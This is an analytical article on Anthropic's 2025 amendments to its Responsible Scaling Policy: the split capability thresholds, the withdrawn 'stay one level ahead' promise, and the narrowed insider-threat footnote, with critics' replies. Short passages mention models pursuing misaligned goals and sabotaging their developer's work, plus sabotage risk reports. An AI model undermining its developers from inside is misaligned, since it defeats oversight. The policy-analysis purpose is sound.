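# Anthropic's 2025 Amendments to Its Responsible Scaling Policy and the Narrowing of Insider-Threat Protection

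## The policy as it stood at the start of 2025

Anthropic, which develops the Claude family of AI models, has published a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) since September 2023. This voluntary document sets out which safeguards its models need as they become more capable. The company amended the policy twice in the first half of 2025. Version 2.1, effective 31 March, revised the levels of dangerous capability that require stronger safeguards. Version 2.2, effective 14 May, narrowed the set of insiders against whom Anthropic must protect its more dangerous models from theft. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic describes the first change as "minor updates" that clarify the policy and the second as "a minor revision".

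A change to a safety policy is a clarification if it makes the company's duties easier to understand without altering them, and a weakening if it releases the company from a duty. A weakening may still be the right decision if the duty protected against very little. The distinction is harder to draw where the old wording was vague, because a new definition can resolve the ambiguity in whichever way requires less of the company. Both amendments are compared here with version 2.0 of the policy, in force from 15 October 2024.

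### Thresholds, standards and the burden of proof

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) pairs Capability Thresholds with Required Safeguards. A Capability Threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a model would pose meaningfully more risk if its safeguards stayed the same. When a model reaches a threshold, Anthropic must have the corresponding Required Safeguards in place.

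The protections come in graded sets that Anthropic calls AI Safety Level (ASL) Standards. At the start of 2025, all its models ran under the second level, ASL-2. ASL-3 was the next level, and Anthropic had not yet written ASL-4. Each level has a Deployment Standard and a Security Standard. The Deployment Standard addresses misuse by people with ordinary access to a model, both customers and employees, through measures such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). The Security Standard addresses theft of the model. A threshold can require one standard without the other, so a change to the Security Standard can matter a good deal even when the rules on misuse stay the same.

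One of the two thresholds in version 2.0 concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model crossed it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and use them. Anthropic measured this help against what the same people could achieve with the online resources available in 2023, assuming they had funding and up to a year but no initial specialized expertise. Crossing the threshold triggered both the deployment and security standards of ASL-3.

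The other threshold concerned AI research and development, and a model could cross it in either of two ways: by fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or by causing a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic put a number on the second. It estimated that the effective compute of leading models, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. That figure is the product of three factors:

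- 4.2 for additional computing power
- 2.8 for more efficient algorithms
- 3 for improvements made after the main training run, which Anthropic estimated informally

"Dramatic acceleration" means that two years of growth, at 35-fold a year, happen in one. That is 35² = 1,225, which the policy rounds to 1,000-fold. This threshold required at least the ASL-3 Security Standard, and Anthropic expected to need stronger security, especially for acceleration. The March amendment split the threshold in two and added a second threshold for weapons.

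Anthropic runs a full assessment when a model reaches four times the effective compute of the last one it fully assessed, or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. It must then show that the model is unlikely to reach any threshold, barring surprising advances in widely accessible methods of improving a finished model. To do this, Anthropic has to map the most likely routes to catastrophe, test the model on them, and forecast how much further training or better prompting would raise the results. The testers must use versions of the model that lack safety training, because an attacker might use a jailbreak or a stolen copy.

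If the showing fails, Anthropic must "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". It has to apply the ASL-3 safeguards and also check that the model does not need ASL-4. According to a footnote, there may be a long period in which models are not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still cannot exclude that they have reached it. Anthropic was in this position with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It reported in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3 and could not rule it out. The exact wording of the ASL-3 standards therefore matters even before anyone has demonstrated that a model is dangerous, because the standards can already apply.

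If Anthropic cannot show that it meets the ASL-3 safeguards, it must restrict deployment and further scaling. It may use interim measures that give the same level of assurance, such as keeping the model on an isolated, single-purpose network. If those measures also fail, Anthropic commits to withdrawing the model from use, or to deleting it if the problem is security. It must also pause the training of any model of equal or greater ability until the Security Standard is in place. Each type of attacker that the standard covers makes it harder for Anthropic to show compliance, so the company has a commercial interest in which attackers are on the list. That interest does not prove that any particular edit to the list is wrong, but it is a reason to read such edits closely.

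### What a thief would get

The Security Standard protects model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that encode what it can do. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which the policy cites as guidance, the research organization RAND explained that weights need guarding because they embody the data, algorithmic improvements and computing power that went into making the model. By the figures RAND cites, the computing power cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights skips all of this and needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the copy. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). It also counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models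 of its day had leaked irreversibly.

Theft of the weights also defeats the Deployment Standard, so for a model over the weapons threshold, that standard works only as long as the Security Standard does. A company can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts only while the model runs on systems it controls. Whoever holds the weights can run the model elsewhere, with what Anthropic calls "persistent and unfettered access", and can continue through the long series of exchanges that the company thinks a weapons project would need. The model's trained refusals offer little further protection, because fine-tuning, a short round of additional training, would probably remove them easily, as Anthropic concedes in a footnote to the Deployment Standard.

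*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) points out that weights can sit on a few secured servers, whereas the know-how behind a model is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. This makes weights easier to defend in that respect. RAND adds that most work with a model does not require unrestricted read access to the full weights, so a company can route that work through interfaces that resist copying. An AI developer can therefore decide, within limits, how many of its own people are in a position to steal a model, and it should be able to count them.

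### The attackers on the list

Under version 2.0, the ASL-3 Security Standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The ASL-2 standard is much weaker, requiring only a system that can probably thwart most opportunistic attackers. The ASL-3 standard also specifies which attackers the company must withstand and which it need not.

| Attacker | ASL-3 Security Standard, version 2.0 |
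|---|---|
| Terrorist organizations | Covered |
| Hacktivists (hackers with a political cause) | Covered |
| Criminal hackers and organized cybercrime groups | Covered |
| Corporate espionage teams | Covered |
| Internal employees | Covered, apart from a narrow exception in a footnote |
| State-sponsored programs that use broad, untargeted techniques | Covered |
| State-sponsored programs that single out Anthropic, by novel attacks or by compromising an insider | Excluded |
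| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources, able to build novel attacks on undiscovered software flaws | Excluded |

Anthropic rewrote its ASL-3 requirements in October 2024 to prescribe fewer specific controls and focus on outcomes. The standard still names areas of work, including access controls, monitoring, audits and the security of outside partners who host the models, and it expects roughly 5–10% of employees to work on security or closely related tasks. It mostly doesn't specify how strong each control must be, so that depends on which attackers are on the list. For example, a control that keeps out a criminal gang may do nothing against an engineer who already has access, but it would meet the standard if the engineer were removed from the list.

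Anthropic justified the exclusions by writing that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase the excluded groups' ability to do harm. A state able to mount novel attacks on a guarded company presumably has its own scientists, and so gains little from a model whose danger lies in helping people with undergraduate training. This reasoning is plausible for a model that has only just reached the weapons threshold, but it does not apply to employees. An engineer who steals the weights may have no weapons expertise, and may pass them to people who have none either.

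The standard therefore covered "internal employees", and the footnote excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. The standard did not specify how to protect against the remaining employees, but the plans that Anthropic posted with version 2.0 in October 2024, which it described as non-binding, give some indication. The company planned to replace standing, high-privilege access to the weights with temporary access that required a hardware security key, a stated justification and an employee's approval. It also planned to have outside testers simulate attacks by insiders.

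The March amendment, version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), made no changes to the two lists of attackers, the insider footnote or the procedure for amendments, so the May amendment revised wording that dated from October 2024.

### Who may change the policy

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy. Anthropic's board of directors must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust on these changes, but the board decides whether to approve them. The Trust is an external body that also receives the company's reports on capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic must publish a new version of the policy before it takes effect. The Responsible Scaling Officer is a staff member responsible for reducing catastrophic risk, mainly by ensuring that the policy is well designed and carried out. Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder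 and its chief science officer, in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*.

The two officers who propose amendments to the policy also apply it. They decide whether a model is safely below a threshold and whether the safeguards for a model above it are good enough, then share the decision with the board and the Trust. There is a practical case for combining these roles, since the people who apply a standard are the first to find out where its wording fails. It also means that the officers who must certify that Anthropic meets the Security Standard can propose changing what the standard covers, and they need only the board's approval to make the change.

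Version 2.0 allowed for two kinds of revision. First, where the wording was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgment of the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer and aim to clarify the passage in the next update. Second, Anthropic might lower its Required Safeguards if a rival developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic's own contribution to the total risk would then be small. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in pressing the US government for regulation.

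Judging by the changelog in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic did not cite a competitor's conduct as grounds for either of the 2025 amendments. The policy has no special rule for a reduction made on any other ground. A proposal to remove a duty goes through the same process as a minor wording change, and the policy does not require Anthropic to state which kind of change it is proposing.

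## Reading the March 2025 amendment: which capabilities call for which safeguards

Most of the changes in version 2.1 are in the table that matches capabilities to safeguards. Anthropic describes the update in its changelog as clarifying which thresholds call for more than ASL-3. Compared with version 2.0, Anthropic also expanded some duties, scaled back one expectation, and withdrew a promise it had made in 2023.

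| Capability | Version 2.0 (October 2024) | Version 2.1 (March 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make and use CBRN weapons | ASL-3 Deployment and Security Standards | CBRN-3: the same |
| Substantially improving the weapons work of a moderately resourced state program | No threshold | CBRN-4: ASL-4 Deployment and Security Standards expected |
| Fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | At least the ASL-3 Security Standard, with higher security expected; a case about misaligned goals expected | AI R&D-4: ASL-3 Security Standard; a case about misaligned goals required |
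| Dramatically accelerating AI progress | As in the row above, with higher security expected here especially | AI R&D-5: at least the ASL-4 Security Standard; a case about misaligned goals expected |

The numbers in the new names don't always match the safety levels. CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 correspond to ASL-3 and ASL-4, but AI R&D-4 requires ASL-3 security and AI R&D-5 requires ASL-4 security.

Anthropic changed only the name of the lower weapons threshold, so this part of the amendment is a clarification. It kept the definition, the comparison with the online resources of 2023, and the safeguards. Cyberattack ability remained on a watch list without a threshold.

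### A second weapons threshold

CBRN-4 applies to a model that could substantially help a state weapons program with moderate resources and its own experts, for example by designing new weapons, speeding up existing processes or removing technical barriers. Anthropic's working definition, given in an appendix, is that a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists could use the model to come close to matching a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. This definition covers only biology, so the company has to decide what "substantially" means for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons without a benchmark.

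Version 2.0 had no threshold at this level. Anthropic had to check that any model needing ASL-3 safeguards did not also need ASL-4 safeguards, but it described the thresholds for that check as "forthcoming". Adding CBRN-4 gave the check a threshold to use. This tightened the policy only modestly, because Anthropic had already promised in version 2.0 to add such thresholds, and in version 2.1 it wrote only that it expects CBRN-4 to require the two ASL-4 standards, whose content it left for a future update. However, Anthropic also set itself a new deadline to describe the safeguards for every threshold as soon as feasible, and in any case before it trains or deploys a model that reaches the threshold.

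The position of this upper threshold matters for security because the ASL-3 standard has to suffice for every model below it. A model that has just become able to guide a science graduate through making a weapon needs ASL-3 security. If its successor could also make a well-funded group with several trained biologists far more dangerous, though still less capable than the best state team, the successor would be more valuable to steal but would still need only ASL-3 security. When Anthropic left further insiders off the ASL-3 list of attackers in May 2025, the exclusion therefore applied to models close to CBRN-4 as well as to models that had barely reached CBRN-3.

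CBRN-4 also bears on Anthropic's decision to exclude states that single the company out from the attackers the standard covers. Anthropic's reason was that the model would give these states no meaningful help. Before March 2025, the policy did not describe what significant help to a state would look like. The amendment does, at least for biology. However, CBRN-4 begins at *substantial* help, while the exclusion assumes no *meaningful* help. In the ordinary sense of these words, a model could help a state enough to undermine the reason for the exclusion but not enough to trigger ASL-4.

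### One research threshold becomes two

Under version 2.0, Anthropic required the ASL-3 Security Standard "at minimum" for a model that could either replace an entry-level researcher or dramatically accelerate progress. Splitting the AI research threshold therefore did not lower a binding ASL-4 requirement to ASL-3.

The amendment did remove an expectation. In the same passage of version 2.0, Anthropic wrote that it expected to need a higher standard that would protect the weights against state-level thieves, "especially in the case of dramatic acceleration". The word "especially" implies that the expectation also covered a model that could merely replace a junior researcher. Anthropic's announcement of that version summarized the security requirement for AI research as "potentially ASL-4 or higher standards". A reader in late 2024 could reasonably have concluded that a model able to do a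 researcher's job would be protected against theft by states.

In version 2.1, Anthropic requires the ASL-3 Security Standard for AI R&D-4, dropping both the words "at minimum" and the expectation of more. The company can fairly call this a clarification, because it had said in a footnote to version 2.0 that it would specify these requirements more precisely later. But it chose the minimum it had set over the higher level it had said it expected. The change is best described as loosening what Anthropic had led readers to expect, without breaching or repealing any binding commitment.

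The amendment's practical effect became visible in May 2025, when Anthropic applied ASL-3 security to Claude Opus 4 because of the weapons threshold. From then on, a model with the same protection could cross AI R&D-4 without needing stronger defense against theft. Neither research threshold calls for a Deployment Standard. It is harder to judge whether ASL-3 security is enough for a model that crosses AI R&D-4 than to establish what the policy's wording requires.

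Anthropic tightened another part of the same row. Under version 2.0 it had only expected to need an "affirmative case" about misaligned goals, meaning goals that a model pursues against its developers' intentions. For AI R&D-4 this case became a requirement. The company must identify the most immediate and relevant risks from such goals and explain how it has brought them down to an acceptable level. Where relevant, the case has to set out:

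- what the model can do
- the evidence about its alignment
- the monitoring and other measures in place
- the reasoning that connects these to the conclusion

At AI R&D-4, Anthropic replaced an expectation of stronger security with a firm duty to argue that the model itself is safe. That duty addresses the danger of a model undermining its developer's work from inside the company. A security standard keeps outsiders away from the weights but does little about this danger. Someone worried mainly about misalignment could regard the change as an improvement, but it is a loss for someone worried about a foreign intelligence service stealing an automated researcher.

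The new duty influenced what Anthropic published even before the company judged that any model had triggered it. In a February 2026 note, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, but that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. It had foreseen this problem when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, and had committed then to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It published the first such report, on Opus 4.6, alongside the note.

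One small deletion may have made that judgment harder to check. In version 2.0, Anthropic defined the ability to replace a researcher "as assessed by performance on representative tasks". Version 2.1 omits those words, and the changelog does not list the omission. The phrase named no tasks or passing score, but it tied the threshold to some kind of test of the work itself. Without it, the company has slightly more freedom in how it decides.

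Both versions also let Anthropic rule out the research thresholds by showing that a model falls short of an easier checkpoint, the ability to carry out on its own a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a human expert two to eight hours. Once a model passes the checkpoint, the company has to test for the full thresholds. AI R&D-4 is much harder to reach than the checkpoint, because doing everything a junior researcher does is considerably harder than completing a day's programming task. The research thresholds require no safeguards for models that fall between the two, although Anthropic aimed to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by the time its models reached the checkpoint.

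### How fast is a dramatic acceleration?

Anthropic also raised the minimum security standard for AI R&D-5, the other half of the split. Version 2.0 had required at least ASL-3 security for dramatic acceleration, and version 2.1 requires at least ASL-4, which Anthropic describes in a single clause as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. Anthropic adds that an even higher standard may be necessary. This is the clearest tightening in the amendment, even though the company had not yet written the ASL-4 standard.

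The definition of the threshold is still two years of growth, at about 35-fold a year, achieved in one year (1,225-fold, rounded to 1,000). At the threshold, the effective compute of the leading model would double about every five weeks instead of the usual ten. The rounding makes little difference, since 1,000-fold growth equals roughly 23 months of progress at the usual rate instead of 24.

The factor of 3 for improvements after the main training run matters more. Anthropic estimated it only informally, and squaring the yearly rate magnifies any error in it:

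| Yearly gain from improvements after training | Growth per year | Two years' growth in one |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 23.5-fold | about 550-fold |
| 3-fold (Anthropic's estimate) | 35.3-fold | about 1,250-fold |
| 4-fold | 47-fold | about 2,200-fold |

The guess could plausibly be off by one in either direction, and that range changes the trigger by a factor of four. Comparing a given year's growth with the threshold involves the same uncertainty, because it also requires estimating that year's gains after training.

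The threshold concerns what a model can *cause*, but it is measured by growth in the effective compute of the world's most capable model, whatever drives that growth. Growth could reach 1,000-fold without any contribution from automated researchers if companies suddenly bought far more chips, and a chip shortage could keep it below that level even while AI systems did most of the research. Anthropic can act on a projection as well as on an observation, so it can at least apply the threshold before a year of such rapid growth has happened.

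The company has since found the idea hard to define. In April 2026, with version 3.1 of the policy, Anthropic explained that a doubled rate of progress meant AI capabilities as a whole advancing twice as fast, though readers could have taken it to mean researchers becoming twice as productive. Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling productivity if researchers still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. In July 2026 the company revised the threshold again to better match the danger it had in mind.

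### The promise to stay one level ahead

The remaining change concerns the order in which Anthropic writes its rules. In the first version of the policy, from September 2023, Anthropic said it could not sensibly define every future safety level at once, because definitions written so early would not last. It instead made "iterative commitments", which were meant to ensure that rules for the next model would always exist. It would define ASL-2 and ASL-3 immediately, ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and so on. Specifically, it committed to define the ASL-4 evaluations, the tests that would warn of the next level of danger, before it first trained an ASL-3 model. This meant that if a model triggered the ASL-3 evaluations, Anthropic would not continue training it until it had defined the ASL-4 evaluations.

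Anthropic had already weakened the promise somewhat by October 2024. In version 2.0, it replaced evaluations fixed in advance with a requirement for a reasoned case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It still committed to adding ASL-4 thresholds and assessing a model against them before deployment, but it no longer mentioned writing the tests before training.

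In the March 2025 changelog, Anthropic wrote that it had decided "not to maintain" its commitment to have the tests for each safety level ready by the time it develops models of the level below. Its reason was that the commitment would complicate the policy needlessly, since the thresholds for different dangers do not fall into neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards, and to add any threshold for which the upgraded safeguards would be too weak.

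The reason has some merit, and the table supports it. AI R&D-4 requires ASL-3 security but no Deployment Standard, while CBRN-3 requires both, so it makes little sense to group capabilities into one "ASL-3" set and one "ASL-4" set above it. Reviewing the full list may also reveal a danger in a field where nobody had thought to define a next level.

The reason does not explain why the company had to give up writing its tests ahead of time. It could have dropped the levels and kept the timing by promising, for each kind of danger separately, to define the tests for the next threshold before training a model that reaches the current one. Under the 2023 wording, not having ASL-4 evaluations was itself a ground for stopping. Under version 2.1, Anthropic reviews its list in parallel with the upgrade, and the review is allowed to end without a new threshold. The company must still complete a follow-up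 assessment before it deploys the model, but by then it has a finished or nearly finished product and a commercial reason to prefer tests that the product will pass. The change loosens the policy. The new deadline for describing safeguards partly makes up for this because it is firm, but it falls only when a model reaches the threshold in question, one full step later than the date Anthropic set itself in 2023.

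### Lovely's criticism and the replies

The withdrawal drew public criticism two months later. On 22 May 2025, the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards, the journalist Garrison Lovely published *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* in his newsletter, Obsolete. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Lovely wrote that it was now treating a model as ASL-3 even though its current policy did not publicly define ASL-4. He accepted that a company may revise its framework in light of new information, but he wanted it to distinguish between clarifying details and going back on a commitment.

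A spokesperson for Anthropic told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the revision of October 2024, after which the safety levels referred to sets of safeguards. This is only a partial answer, because although Version 2.0 did change the scheme, its changelog does not mention withdrawing the promise about the next level. And since Anthropic decided in March 2025 "not to maintain" the commitment, it presumably considered it still in force until then. The spokesperson also rejected the suggestion that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, citing the policy's procedure for amendments. That procedure specifies who may withdraw a promise but does not limit which promises they may withdraw.

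After publication, Anthropic contacted Lovely again to say that its policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. He added this to the article and noted that the company had recorded the change in a marked-up copy of the policy, but he held to his main point. The original promise, Obsolete noted, had also covered "warning sign evaluations," which the policy did not contain.

Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic but posts in a personal capacity, made a stronger version of the company's reply. He said that the claim that ASL-4 was undefined was false, named CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 as the ASL-4 thresholds, and said that Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 for both before release and found that it reached neither. He was right about CBRN-4, which had been in the policy since March, in a table that Anthropic carried over unchanged into version 2.2. But AI R&D-4 requires ASL-3 security, so he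 was wrong to call it an ASL-4 threshold. The research threshold that requires ASL-4 is AI R&D-5.

The two sides were partly talking about different things, because "define ASL-4" can mean three:

| What "ASL-4" might refer to | Position when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|
| The capabilities that call for ASL-4 | Defined in the policy as CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 |
| The tests that would detect them | Not in the policy; Anthropic reported its tests for CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 with the model |
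| The safeguards themselves | Not defined, beyond the aim of protecting weights against state-level theft |

Lovely's claim that the policy did not define ASL-4 was therefore too broad, and the replies to it were weaker than they seemed. Anthropic tested the model before releasing it, but this does not establish that it had written the tests before training, as it had committed to doing in 2023. In a footnote to the first policy, Anthropic also said that it used "ASL-N" primarily for a specific set of safety measures. On that usage, defining ASL-4 meant writing down the measures, which Anthropic had not done.

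A reader offered a narrower defense in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic had applied ASL-3 as a precaution, without determining that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so perhaps it had never "reached" ASL-3 and had not technically broken its promise. The argument works for the promise's loose wording but less well for the detailed wording, which depended on whether a model triggered the ASL-3 evaluations, not on whether anyone had confirmed the danger. It also matters little, because Anthropic had withdrawn the promise on 31 March 2025, less than eight weeks before it released the first model to which the promise would have applied.

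## Reading the May 2025 amendment: which employees the security standard no longer covers

The amendment of 14 May 2025 changed a single footnote, attached to the words "internal employees" in the ASL-3 list of attackers. In it, Anthropic specifies how much protection the standard requires against its own staff. The footnote is two sentences long in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and four in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

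| | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic will mitigate | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| Who falls outside the standard | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Definitions | None | One each for "basic" and "sophisticated" insider risk, both based on access |
| When Anthropic will strengthen these protections | "as a part of our ASL-4 preparations" | As part of "ongoing preparations for higher security levels" |

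Under the old wording, Anthropic had to protect against "most insider risk". That is an amount, so to know whether it had done enough, the company needed to estimate the total risk from insiders and where that risk lay. An auditor would have struggled with such a vague phrase, but it directed attention to the most dangerous people. If an engineer who handles the weights every day is more likely to steal them than a recruiter is, guarding only against recruiters would not cover most of the risk. The new phrase, "basic insider risk", refers to a type of person, an insider without access. An auditor can check that against a list of permissions, so the amendment made the duty clearer. It also made the duty easier to meet, because the people it now concerns have the least opportunity to steal anything.

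The change to the closing sentence matters less. The old wording tied future improvements to the ASL-4 standard, which Anthropic had neither written nor set a date for. It did at least specify that the improvements would come with the next level, while the new wording allows them to come with any step toward any higher level.

### From one narrow exclusion to two broad ones

Version 2.1 excluded an employee from the standard only if a government had compromised them and they were highly sophisticated. Version 2.2 joins the two conditions with "or", so either one is enough, and it drops the word "highly". The exclusion now also covers sophisticated employees whom no government has compromised, and employees whom a government has compromised but who are not sophisticated.

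The two halves of the new exclusion differ in how much they changed. The half that excludes employees compromised by a state is close to a clarification. For example, a foreign government might threaten the relatives of an office manager who has no access to the weights. The footnote in version 2.1 covered this person, who is not highly sophisticated. But the main text of both versions excludes state programs that specifically target Anthropic, and it lists "insider compromise" as one method they might use. Version 2.1 was therefore inconsistent about the office manager, and version 2.2 resolved the inconsistency by excluding them.

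The security standard no longer covers an engineer who works with the weights and wants to sell them to a criminal gang. It did until 14 May 2025, because no state is involved and version 2.1 did not exclude employees based on what they could access.

On the test set out at the start, this half of the amendment is a weakening, because it releases Anthropic from a duty. A defender of the amendment could reply that the old standard never clearly covered the engineer. This has some force, since Anthropic had promised to mitigate only "most" insider risk, and the few people with access may have belonged to the remainder. But the old footnote listed the insiders it left out, and an engineer acting for money was not among them. Anthropic also wrote in the changelog that the update "excludes" sophisticated and state-compromised insiders, and that only the narrower group had been "explicitly excluded"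 before, rather than describing the change as a clarification of "most".

Version 2.2 also uses "sophisticated" in an unusual way, to describe an insider's access. Version 2.1 didn't define the word, and most readers would have taken it to describe skill. Under the new definition, a newly hired engineer with permission to use the right servers is a sophisticated insider, while a veteran hacker in another department without that permission is a basic one.

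The policy's main text does not mention this. It still lists "internal employees" among the attackers the standard covers, and elsewhere the policy summarizes the standard as protection against non-state attackers, which would include a disgruntled engineer. Anthropic's May 2025 report on activating ASL-3 is more exact and lists "basic insiders" among the covered attackers, although an appendix reprints the policy's "internal employees".

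The standard still protects against employees who would have to break in. A basic insider starts with a badge, a laptop and an account, and must then steal a colleague's credentials, exploit a flaw or otherwise gain permissions that the job does not provide. Anthropic calls this privilege escalation and lists it among the six main routes of attack it considered. The danger is real, but it is much the same as that from an outside hacker who has taken over an ordinary employee's account. Insiders are a distinct threat because some of them do not need to break in, and the amended standard no longer covers those employees.

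### An overlap in the definitions, and a worked example

Anthropic defines a basic insider as one who "does not have persistent or time-limited access" to the systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider "has persistent access or can request time-limited access" to the same systems. These definitions overlap, because an employee who has no access today but can request it meets both. Anthropic has therefore both promised to protect the weights against this employee and declared the employee out of scope.

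The definitions also leave a small gap. Suppose a manager arranges an afternoon's access for a contractor who could not have requested it. The contractor is not a basic insider, because they have time-limited access, but they are not a sophisticated insider either, because they have no persistent access and cannot request access. Such cases are probably rare, whereas the overlap could include a large part of the technical staff.

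In a hypothetical firm of 1,000 employees, 30 have persistent access to the systems that process the weights, 270 can request temporary access, and 700 have no access and cannot request it. The counts below exclude anyone a state has compromised.

| Wording | Employees outside the standard | Employees the standard covers |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2.1 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Version 2.2, if those who can request access count as basic | 30 | 970 |
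| Version 2.2, if those who can request access count as sophisticated | 300 | 700 |

The broader exclusion is the more natural reading. Anthropic's definition of basic insiders uses "have" for people who hold temporary access, while its definition of sophisticated insiders uses "can request", which describes an ability that people keep whether or not they are using it. Still, the text does not settle the point, and under the policy's rule for unintended ambiguity, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide it.

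Even the narrower reading gives less protection than the figure of 30 suggests. When the firm grants one of the 270 a request for time-limited access, that person stops being a basic insider until the access expires. The standard would therefore not cover these employees during the period when they could most easily steal the weights.

The share of all staff excluded is an incomplete measure of the gap. Whether it is 3% or 30%, the exclusion applies to everyone who has access to the relevant systems at a given moment. The 700 employees whom the standard covers on either reading would first have to break in. A low percentage would show that few people could exploit the gap, but not that the standard still protects against insiders who can reach the weights.

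### Is the change small?

Anthropic called the amendment minor but did not publish the figures an outsider would need to check that claim. In the changelog, Anthropic refers to a "relatively small number of employees" who might be capable of stealing a model. It does not say how many there are, or whether they are the sophisticated insiders mentioned in the footnote.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned the description in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025) on 23 May 2025, the day after Anthropic activated the standard. He objected that nobody outside the company knew what fraction of employees could get this access, and that Anthropic had not explained the phrase "systems that process model weights". He guessed that the phrase includes any employee who can work on the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface. If so, he wrote, the fraction could be high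 and the reduction in required security large.

At its narrowest, the phrase covers only the few machines from which a person could copy the weights as a file. A broader reading covers every server that runs or trains a model, and therefore the researchers who launch experiments on those servers and the engineers who maintain them. Read literally, the phrase might even cover an employee who chats with an internal copy of Claude, since the request runs on a machine that processes weights, though Anthropic is very unlikely to have meant that. In the hypothetical firm, moving from the narrow reading to the broad one could raise the number of sophisticated insiders from 300 to 600 without changing anyone's job.

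Evidence on how AI developers work gives Greenblatt's guess some support. RAND observed in 2024 that many existing workflows give users full access to the weights, including popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. Anthropic does a lot of interpretability research, so it may have many people who occasionally need that access. However, Anthropic said in its non-binding plans of October 2024 that it would give researchers tools that work without direct access to the weights, which would reduce the number of sophisticated insiders. Greenblatt's estimate remains a guess, as he presented it, but the evidence does show that readers had to take the description "minor" on trust.

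Greenblatt also argued that a large exclusion would weaken protection against attackers the standard still covers. Organized criminals commonly hack an employee to use their access. If a company's defenses would fail against an engineer, he doubted they would hold against a gang using that engineer's account. RAND similarly writes that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as them.

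Greenblatt's argument is sound but limited, because an outsider with a stolen account can do less than the account's owner. The owner has the physical security key, knows which reasons for access sound plausible and can ask a colleague for approval face to face. A company could therefore stop most account thieves but not the employee. The argument applies best to defenses that mainly check who is requesting access, since a successful impostor passes those checks, and less well to defenses that require a second person or a physical object.

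His other concern was about oversight by employees. Employees who understand security can judge their company's defenses by asking how easily they could steal the weights themselves. Under version 2.1, an engineer who saw an easy way to do it had grounds to report that Anthropic was failing its own standard. Under version 2.2, the same engineer may have found only a risk from sophisticated insiders, which the policy permits. Staff can still use the policy's channel for raising concerns about risk in general, but their own ability to steal the weights is no longer enough to support a report of noncompliance.

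These counts all assume that an insider is someone who works for Anthropic. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that the policy does not fully define "insider", so people could also dispute whether the term includes staff at the cloud companies that host the models.

### The controls Anthropic reported anyway

Attackers whom the standard no longer covers still face obstacles. In its report on activating ASL-3, Anthropic described more than 100 new security controls, several of which directly affect employees with access.

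The most relevant safeguard is two-party control, the system of security keys, justifications and approvals that Anthropic had planned in October 2024. A second person must approve each employee's request for access to the weights when it is made, and the access later expires automatically. Where the system applies without exceptions, an engineer acting alone can no longer reach the weights unnoticed, and a hacker who takes over one account also needs a second person's approval.

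Anthropic also began to limit how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the model weights. A leading model's weights make a very large file, so a slow enough connection gives security staff time to notice the copying and block it. Other controls include permissions limited to what each role requires, extra reviews of some changes to sensitive code, automated alerts about unusual activity, and decoys that reveal an intruder who touches them.

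These controls are substantial, and an engineer planning a theft in late May 2025 probably faced more obstacles than one planning it a year earlier. Anthropic's actual defenses against insiders may well have improved in the same month that it narrowed its promise about them. But to meet the standard, Anthropic must also argue in its internal Safeguards Report that the controls together leave the weights "highly protected" against each attacker in scope.

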